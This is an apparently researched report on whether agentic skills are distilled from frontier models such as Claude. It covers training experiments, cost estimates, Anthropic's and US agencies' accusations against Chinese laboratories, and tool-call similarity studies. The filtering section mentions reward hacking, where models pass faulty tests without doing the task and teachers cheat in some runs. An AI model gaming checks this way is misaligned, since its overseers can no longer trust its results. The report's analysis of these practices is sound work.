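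Anthropic goes further and claims that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology, even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about the subject. Anthropic argues that the student acquires the teacher's general reasoning, which improves its work on almost everything. Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2023, when students improved only on tasks that the data covered well.

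Both could be right. The 2023 student models were small and trained mostly on finished answers, whereas a large model may already have a good deal of biological knowledge and lack only the ability to reason with it. *Kimi-Dev* offers some support for such transfer, since training its student to reason about single questions seemed to help it in long agent runs. But that transfer was within software repair. Anthropic's claim about biology is much stronger and needs published evidence.

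### Training at the frontier

The student models for coding in these experiments had between 7 and 106 billion parameters, and all the large gains came from Qwen2.5 models that had hardly learned to act as agents. Leading laboratories no longer start with models this weak. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified before He and colleagues trained it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about as much when it served as the teacher for SWE-smith, although in a different harness, so another 5,000 of its runs would probably teach Qwen3.5-9B very little. A developer near the frontier needs runs on tasks that its own model can't yet do, and these are scarcer and more expensive to collect.

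The starting scores of recent models also can't serve as an imitation-free baseline. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on Claude's reasoning. If so, both the student and the teacher in He and colleagues' main experiment had already learned from Claude, and the scores in the first row of their table include any effect of that training.

The experiments cover a narrow range of data as well. Skywork's curve stops at 8,209 runs. At 30 exchanges per run, ten million exchanges would make more than 300,000 runs, about 40 times as many, and nobody has published a curve that extends that far. The runs were also short. SWE-smith capped them at 75 steps and Skywork at 100, while some office tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take several hundred.

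A large laboratory would also follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which might have produced the same ability without the copied runs. Testing this would require training two copies of a frontier model, only one of them on the teacher's runs, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, even with a small model.

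## The case that agentic skills are worth copying

The experiments show that a weak student can gain a good deal from a teacher's runs. Whether a developer should want those runs also depends on what they cost, what the skill would earn, and how else the developer could have acquired it. The argument for copying has five premises:

1. Public text holds few records of competent multi-step work.
2. Discovering such behaviour through reinforcement learning is expensive.
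3. Programs can check many agent runs, so a copier can discard the bad ones.
4. Customers spend heavily on coding and other agents.
5. Copying costs little compared with development.

All five are at least partly true, but they don't hold equally well for every skill.

### What public records leave out

Programmers have published an enormous amount of code and long discussions of its faults. SWE-fixer, a public training set, holds 115,000 real tasks from 856 repositories. But SWE-smith (Yang et al.) points out that issues and pull requests alone don't include a working copy of the software, so nobody can run a proposed repair to see whether it works. A model trained on them learns what repairs look like, or is rewarded for text that resembles the original repair. SWE-gym does include working copies, but it has only 2,400 tasks and takes up 6 terabytes.

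Synthetic tasks solve the storage problem. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks fit into 295 gigabytes because tasks from the same repository share an environment. Yang and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench's method would need 50 to 150 terabytes for the same number. But a model still has to attempt each task to produce a record of solving it, and the quality of that record depends on the model.

Open-weight models can also supply such records, which weakens the premise considerably for coding. For example, anyone can download the collection of runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Han and colleagues used both Claude and the open MiniMax 2.5 as teachers. They found that closed models often planned long tasks more cleanly and repaired code more reliably, while open models offered more runs and more varied behaviour.

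For coding, then, the scarce records are those of work that open models can't yet do. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. By that measure, a copier gains roughly four months of progress. This may understate the value of copying, because the lag might be longer if no open-weight developer had learned from closed models. The estimate is also for models in general, and the gap could be wider for computer use, where good recordings are scarce.

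### The price of practice

A developer that has no runs from a teacher model can let its own model practise, which requires environments and tasks with a verifier. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Suppliers and buyers disclose little, so these prices are recollections of deals, not audited figures. The table adds two examples of automatic production, one from *The Training Grounds* (2026).

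| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A planted bug with tests | 3 cents | SWE-smith |
| An environment written by a coding agent | $4 | *The Training Grounds* |
| A task from a specialist supplier | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A replica of a website | $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A detailed replica of a product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

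A replica can host hundreds of tasks, so these environments cost less per task than the table suggests. If each is used for 200 tasks, the website adds $100 per task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. Total spending can still be large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas for its ChatGPT agent, which would cost at least $4 million at the usual price. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

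The attempts themselves also cost money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, and could have earned $15 per million tokens by serving customers instead:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

If five training runs use the task, the total is $2,400. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for 2026. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that the three were seeing in August 2025, the cost would be $96 for one training run and $480 for five.

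Erdil and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, and conclude that laboratories will soon pay thousands of dollars per task. An estimate discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead puts the compute for one hard software task at $10 to $1,000. A reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, so outsiders don't seem to know the cost to within a factor of ten.

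A task can cost $2,000, although software can produce one for a few cents. Erdil and colleagues argue that poor tasks waste the expensive compute used on them. *The Training Grounds* warns that an agent trained only in clean, predictable environments will fail in real use. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website replicas are broken. But SWE-smith's cheap bugs raised a weak model to 40% on SWE-bench Verified, so quality probably matters most for models that already do well.

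Copying still requires environments, because the teacher has to act somewhere while the copier records it, and the student needs somewhere to practise if it is to go beyond imitation. Copying mainly reduces the number of attempts and the amount of difficult engineering needed. Barber and Denain explain that fine-tuning can use a single good run, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts at a task with different results. One founder told them that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build.

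### Filtering with imperfect checks

A copier can buy many runs and use tests to keep the ones that pass, but the tests are often faulty. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important quality in an environment is resistance to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. One researcher noted that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering decisions than others.

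These faults do more harm in reinforcement learning than in copying. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its scores for thousands of attempts, so if it finds a hole in the verifier, it learns to use that hole more often. A copier applies the verifier to a teacher's finished runs. The teacher will still have cheated in some of them, but its scores aren't used to train it, so copying doesn't push it towards cheating. Barber and Denain report that fine-tuning is more practical where good runs are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build.

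Passing runs can also contain a lot of wasted steps. Han and colleagues found that teacher models reread files, repeated tests without changing anything, and made edits they later overwrote. The researchers removed steps that could be deleted without breaking the final result, which gave the student model shorter examples of the same repair. This works because a program can check the result again after each cut.

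Much office work has no such program. A test can confirm that a spreadsheet contains the right total, but not that a market analysis addresses the right questions. A copier can have a person or a language model grade the analysis, at greater cost or with less certainty. The premise holds well for software and for office tasks with a definite end state, but rather poorly for advice, writing and open-ended research.

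### What customers pay for

Coding agents have quickly become a large business, though the published figures measure different things. The revenue figures here are annualised, meaning they project recent revenue over a full year. *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates $2.5 billion for Claude Code and $2 billion for Cursor by February 2026, and $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex in January. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $14 billion for the same February, which would make Claude Code about 18% of Anthropic's total. Coding's full share must be higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools.

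By June, the market had grown well beyond those figures. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) estimates that the six largest coding assistants together earned more than $30 billion a year. That estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's model of the industry and may count revenue that Sacra leaves out.

Another common figure, 54%, is Anthropic's share of what companies spend on AI for coding, though it is easy to misread as the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces it to a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

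Office work now brings in less per user than coding, but developers are betting that it will become lucrative too. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who use Claude's enterprise version for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic also reports that Claude Cowork, its computer-use agent for office work, spread faster after its release in January 2026 than Claude Code had at the same stage. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected tasks such as expense reports and customer records to become a major area of training.

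Demand for coding agents could also level off. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but grew by only about 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may mean demand is nearing saturation. But DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek* reports that Jellyfish, which sells analysis tools to software teams, found that spending on coding agents had grown tenfold since January and was still only about 2% of engineering costs. Spending therefore has plenty of room to grow if the agents are worth their price.

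A cheaper model with copied agentic skills would find buyers, though the copier would not automatically gain the original developer's customers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies resisting high AI bills, including one that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Anthropic warns investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is hard to replace with another model because companies have built it into their testing and compliance systems.

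### What 5,000 runs would cost

Suppose a copier wants 5,000 coding runs, about as many as SWE-smith used. Each run takes 50 steps, and the context grows steadily to 40,000 tokens. Every request sends the whole history again, so the model reads an average of 20,000 tokens at each step, or 1 million over the run. It writes 500 tokens per step, or 25,000 in all. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the runs cost

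5,000 × (1 × $4 + 0.025 × $20) = 5,000 × $4.50 = $22,500

Nearly nine-tenths of this cost is for input, most of which the model has already processed. Providers usually charge much less for repeated input they have cached, so the true bill could be lower, though failed attempts would raise it. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses the June 2026 cost of Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0.

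| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| The original example | $22,500 |
| 90% of the input comes from a cache at a tenth of the price | $6,300 |
| The teacher charges $10 and $50, the list prices of Claude Fable 5.1 | $56,250 |
| Only 36% of attempts succeed, as in SWE-smith | $62,500 |
| 300,000 runs instead of 5,000 | $1.35 million |
| 5,000 fully completed runs of long computer-use tasks | about $1.75 million |

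Training the student adds little to the cost at this scale. Three passes over 5,000 records of 40,000 tokens come to 600 million tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 80 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At a few dollars an hour, this would cost a few hundred dollars. Larger models need proportionally more compute.

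Staff cost far more than either. Three engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $225,000 over three months, ten times the token bill. They would have to prepare environments, run the harness, filter the results and find out why the first student model performs badly. A company that breaches a provider's terms also risks losing its access and facing legal action, which these figures don't include.

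Anthropic claimed in February that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. It gave no figures for either distillation or development. The cost of development can't be worked out from its accounts, because the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 covers both training its models and serving customers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. That figure isn't comparable with the $22,500, because it pays for far more than one skill and 5,000 runs don't reproduce a frontier model.

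A fairer comparison gives both methods the same 5,000 tasks. A copier who wants one success per task needs about 14,000 attempts if 36% succeed, while reinforcement learning with 64 attempts per task needs 320,000. At $4.50 per attempt, the copier would pay $62,500 and the developer using reinforcement learning would pay $1.44 million, about 23 times as much. The real ratio is probably smaller, because the second developer runs its own model and doesn't pay a competitor's profit margin. Both developers also need the tasks, which at $1,000 each would cost $5 million, more than the copier saves on attempts.

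Copying therefore looks very cheap when tasks are cheap and the student is weak. It may still save money for a strong student that needs expensive tasks and long runs, but far less than one would expect from the token bill.

### How the case differs between skills

The table ranks the four skills by how well each premise holds, with 1 for the strongest. The ranks are judgements based on the evidence so far, and neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

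| Premise | Coding | Tool use | Computer use | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records are scarce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Practice is expensive | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Programs can check success | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Customers pay for it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Copying is cheap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Coding has the best verifiers and the most revenue. It also has the widest choice of lawful alternatives to copying. A developer would get a useful skill by copying a leading coding agent, but it could get much of that skill from public repositories and open-weight teachers.

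Tool use takes few resources to copy or to learn through practice, because runs are short and a model can simulate the tools. Customers rarely buy it separately, though nearly every business agent depends on it.

Computer use seems to need a teacher most, because recordings are rare, environments are costly and many tasks need a handmade check. But those conditions also make the teacher's runs expensive. Each completed long task costs about $350, so a copier would probably choose shorter tasks or collect only the difficult parts.

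Orchestration is the skill with the weakest case for copying. Runs are long, it is hard to tell which decision led to success, and a skill learned with one set of subagents may not work with another. Developers can also improve orchestration with prompts and a better harness. A copier might still want a few hundred good plans to start its own training.

### Copying and staying behind

A copied model reaches customers later than the model it learned from, and customers switch to newer models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If collecting runs and training a student takes several months, the copy may arrive when customers are already moving to the teacher's successor, and the copier then has to start again. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax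 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher, because a model that learns from a verifier can find solutions no teacher has shown it. In the coding experiments, no student outperformed its strongest teacher by imitation alone. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis credit reinforcement learning in particular with bringing out the coding abilities of today's assistants. A laboratory that spent its budget on copied runs and neglected its own environments would have little to train on once it had caught up.

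This counterargument is convincing about leadership but weaker about commercial value, because a follower can earn money without leading. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the followers' share of spending was much smaller than their share of traffic. Vercel may not be typical, and these figures don't show how much of the followers' success came from copying.

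Copying also works well with reinforcement learning, because copied runs can supply the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Training on a small set of a teacher's runs could bring many harder tasks into that range. This head start is probably the best reason for a laboratory that is behind to copy, and it requires far fewer runs than reproducing the teacher's whole skill.

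A better coding agent can also help its owner build the next model. In Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, ran experiments and produced training data. At customer prices, Claude's monthly use inside the company has been worth more than its spending on staff, excluding shares, since April. Those prices include Anthropic's margin, and the volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. If the benefit is still large, a follower has reason to want a strong coding agent even if it never sells one. But the leader gets the same benefit, so copying wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap.

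## The evidence that agentic skills have been copied

A company that accuses a rival of copying its agents usually claims that the rival collected the agents' outputs and trained a model on them, and that the model's ability comes from that training. The company can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to show that somebody collected outputs. Showing that the rival trained on them is harder, because training happens on the rival's computers, which the company normally can't inspect. The claim about ability is harder still, because it depends on how good the model would have been without the copied outputs, and nobody has that version to test.

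### Collecting the outputs

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |

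MiniMax made about four-fifths of these exchanges and targeted only agentic skills. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign mainly concerned reasoning and grading, so it is weak evidence about agentic skills.

Anthropic linked the traffic to the laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If accurate, these links are strong evidence that the laboratories were behind the traffic, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them.

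In September 2026, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collecting reasoning on agentic tasks, software engineering, kernel development and long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude, collecting reasoning |
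| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Passing on requests from users of coding harnesses, collecting reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning, grading, writing tasks and tests |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying coding sessions, grading, rebuilding developers' environments |

The totals are a poor basis for ranking the laboratories because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek made more than three times as many exchanges per day. Alibaba's total of 151 million also overlaps with an earlier figure of 28.8 million, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The earlier figure covers 22 April to 5 June. It is based on an Anthropic disclosure and appears in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*,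 an October 2026 report from an American think tank.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the results. DeepSeek selected requests from people using coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. The customers' requests gave both companies realistic tasks, which laboratories otherwise have to buy or invent.

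Xiaomi's own MiMo model first served the customer, often in a coding harness, and Xiaomi later replayed the saved session through Claude. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether Claude proposed an action at each point in a session. If it did, Xiaomi would have had almost exactly the data that DAgger uses, which consists of a teacher's choices in situations the student reached.

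### Why exchanges don't measure learning

Some exchanges add no new training material. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, most of which cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected. A single piece of Claude's reasoning could therefore be counted twice, once when Claude wrote it and again when Claude cleaned it up. Other exchanges were for grading, or were customer requests that the laboratory may never have saved.

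Even if all 13 million of MiniMax's exchanges came from coding runs, they would make only 260,000 runs of 50 exchanges each. If 36% of those runs succeeded, as in SWE-smith, there would be about 94,000 successful runs, and many of those might be repeated attempts at the same tasks.

A small collection of exchanges can also have a large effect. In the Kimi-Dev experiment, 100 runs by Claude turned a well-prepared student model into a competent agent. Those runs contained at most 7,500 exchanges, a twentieth of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The size of a campaign is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know what the student could already do.

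The counts leave out some copying. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought transcripts of Claude sessions from data vendors. The sessions were originally the ordinary work of unrelated customers, and Anthropic gives no count of them.

To estimate what a student model learned, one would want to know how many distinct successful runs it was trained on, which tasks they covered, and how it scored before and after training. The accused laboratories have this information, but Anthropic probably doesn't.

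### The joint advisory

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory covers Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It lists software engineering among the skills that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax copied, and agentic functions among those that DeepSeek and StepFun copied. It also says that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it, which is a much stronger claim than a count of exchanges could support.

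Some of its dates are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the 12 came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Neither can have helped to train the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025.

The agencies may have given the wrong end date, or used "R1 and V3" for later versions too. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, and a late version could have learned from both models. The accusation may therefore be right in substance, but this list doesn't show which outputs went into which model, and one would need to know that to show that DeepSeek trained on them.

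The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also open to question. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in the last stages of training but is unlikely to have used them earlier. According to Anthropic's September account, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on during the ten-day period went to Claude Opus. The only laboratory that Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had other information.

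OpenAI had already told American lawmakers, in a February 2026 letter, that DeepSeek was distilling US models. This makes OpenAI a second accuser, though one with a similar commercial interest.

### Signs of training

A provider can sometimes see part of the training process when a laboratory uses the provider's model to run it. Anthropic reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. It also reports that Zhipu had Claude standardise the reasoning the company had collected and filter training data. Such requests are much more direct evidence than a large volume of suspicious prompts, because they concern training itself.

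Anthropic also claims that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which models were trained on them. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so it can't have trained those on the 151 million exchanges from May to July. It could have used earlier exchanges, and the joint advisory accuses it of using Claude to improve its models' software engineering in late 2025.

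The evidence on MiniMax is mostly about timing. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the traffic matched the company's public product plans. Both facts fit distillation well, but they would also fit a company using Claude to write code, as the advisory reports MiniMax did, or to test its own model before a release.

The clearest evidence of training on US models' outputs comes from Chinese researchers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work, a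 direct example of copying orchestration. An earlier paper from the same university describes turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The OpenCUA project also disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for its computer-use recordings, some of which Moonshot had annotated. These publications show that researchers in China have used the outputs of American models to train their own models in agentic skills, and that some did so openly. They don't show what went into commercial models such as Kimi K3, because companies rarely publish their full training data.

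### Similar habits with tools

Outsiders can also look for signs of training in how models behave. *When Agents Look the Same*, the April 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that divides tool calls into mandatory and optional ones, compares 18 models from eight developers on 150 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and τ²-Bench. The researchers compared each model's tool calls with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode, where it reasons before acting.

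In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude and Kimi-K2 first looked her up by email address, while GPT-5 used her name and postcode from the start. All three completed the exchange. The email lookup was optional, so a shared preference for it may be evidence of shared training.

The study's action-graph score (AGS) is the average of three measures:

AGS = (S_node + S_seq + S_dep) / 3

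S_node is the share of optional tools that both models use or both leave out. If a task has four optional tools and two models differ only in whether they open the customer's profile, S_node is 3/4. S_seq compares how often each model looks something up just before a change, checks just after it, and retries the same tool after an error. S_dep compares how the models feed the results of one call into later ones, including the longest chain of dependent calls.

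These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | S_node | S_seq | S_dep | AGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 79.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 90.4 | 77.9 |
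| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 71.5 |

Kimi-K2 (thinking) is almost as similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Opus 4.1 is, although Anthropic made both Claude models. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi inherited behaviour from Claude. But plain Kimi-K2 is less similar to Sonnet 4.5 than GPT-4.1 is. Moonshot released plain Kimi-K2 in July 2025, before Sonnet 4.5 existed, so it could have trained only the later thinking version on Sonnet 4.5, which the US agencies list among Moonshot's sources. Reasoning before acting may also have made the thinking version more similar to Sonnet 4.5, though it had no consistent effect on other models' scores.

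The score is less precise than the table suggests. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 have an AGS of 87.2% in one of the study's 50-task comparisons and 82.1% in another, so a gap of 0.3 points is not meaningful. S_dep also barely distinguishes between models that link their calls at all. It measures the angle between two sets of three numbers. Two of the numbers are rates between 0 and 1, and the third, which dominates the result, is the length of the longest chain. For example, a model with the values (0.5, 3, 0.3) and one with (0.9, 5, 0.1) would get an S_dep of 0.997, despite clear differences in how they work.

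To test the score on a known case of distillation, the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 of Claude's runs. Its AGS with Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its AGS with DeepSeek's R1, which had supplied no runs, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A simpler similarity score, based on how many edits would turn one model's graph of tool calls into the other's, rose by about the same amount for both (0.23 and 0.20), so only the AGS distinguished the teacher from the other model.

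This is good evidence that the score responds to distillation, though it comes from one student, one teacher and one control. The training runs also covered the same airline and retail domains as the benchmark, which a real copier's data might not. Most of the rise came from S_dep, while agreement on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60.

The experiment doesn't establish what score would indicate copying. After training on Claude's runs, the student had an AGS of 0.72 with Claude, lower than GPT-5's 0.761 in the main comparison. A model known to have trained on Claude's runs can therefore score lower than one that nobody in this dispute has accused of copying Claude. The evidence of copying was the change in the student's score after training, and outsiders can't measure that change for Kimi because they don't have a version from before any such training.

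Several other things could make two agents alike:

- **The harness.** In a small test on 14 tasks, moving GPT-5 and Claude from a plain harness to OpenHands raised their agreement on optional tools from 0.21 to 0.76. The main study used one plain harness for all models, but a model may keep habits from the harness it trained in.
- **An unusual comparison.** All seven models from other developers that the researchers compared with both Claude and GPT-5 were closer to Claude, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps they all learned from Claude, but it seems at least as likely that GPT-5 simply behaves unusually.
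- **Indirect inheritance.** A model can pick up Claude's habits from public transcripts, or from an open-weight teacher that had learned from Claude.
- **Similar practice.** Developers who reward agents for careful customer service may all end up with agents that check a record twice.

The similarity also depends on whether the agents succeed. When both models being compared completed a task, Kimi-K2 (thinking)'s use of optional tools matched Claude's far more than GPT-5's (0.661 against 0.143). When both failed, it matched GPT-5's slightly more (0.387 against 0.355), although the order of its tool calls was still closer to Claude's.

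Yang and colleagues also had a language model compare the agents' wording. Kimi-K2 (thinking) scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to Claude, GPT-5 scored 2.70, and both Kimi and Claude often used exclamations such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!". But Yang and colleagues told the judge that it was looking for signs of distillation, which may have made it more likely to find them. The student model in the experiment also came to sound more like R1, even though it had never trained on R1's text.

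The study makes it somewhat more likely that Kimi-K2 (thinking) learned from Claude, directly or indirectly. It can't show that Kimi's ability came from Claude, because the optional calls the two models share may be habits that contribute little to success.

### Denials and interests

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. In June, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Moonshot has denied using distillation to improve Kimi K3 and credits its own changes to the model's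 architecture, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting in Ukrainian.

Some independent researchers also doubted the claims about K3, citing a lack of evidence, and some of them highlighted the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, July 2026). Those innovations don't rule out copying, since a laboratory can improve its architecture and also train on a rival's outputs.

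Beijing rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. The Straits Times reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu they defended distillation but told American officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

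Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported US limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. If Chinese laboratories caught up by copying, their progress doesn't prove that the limits have failed. The agencies are part of the US government, which tightened the limits in November 2026. On the other side, Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and the expert it quoted against Anthropic in June had been a dean at the research institute of SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't establish who is right.

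The charge of a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as early training data for its Inkling model. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic could be accused of training on pirated books and other people's web articles.

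The Inkling case differs from the accusations in at least one respect, because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model and its licence may well have allowed training on its outputs. If Kimi did learn from Claude, though, some of Claude's habits could have passed through Kimi to Thinking Machines, an American competitor. A test of Inkling's behaviour might then find signs of Claude even if Thinking Machines had not breached any terms.

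### Whether copying explains the ability

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these people is named, and neither side gave a figure for how much of the progress came from distillation.

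On the capability index SCSP uses, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November. Copying might have contributed to the narrowing, but so might other work by Chinese laboratories in those years. SCSP favours stronger protection against distillation, but it acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that convergence doesn't prove causation. It also treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

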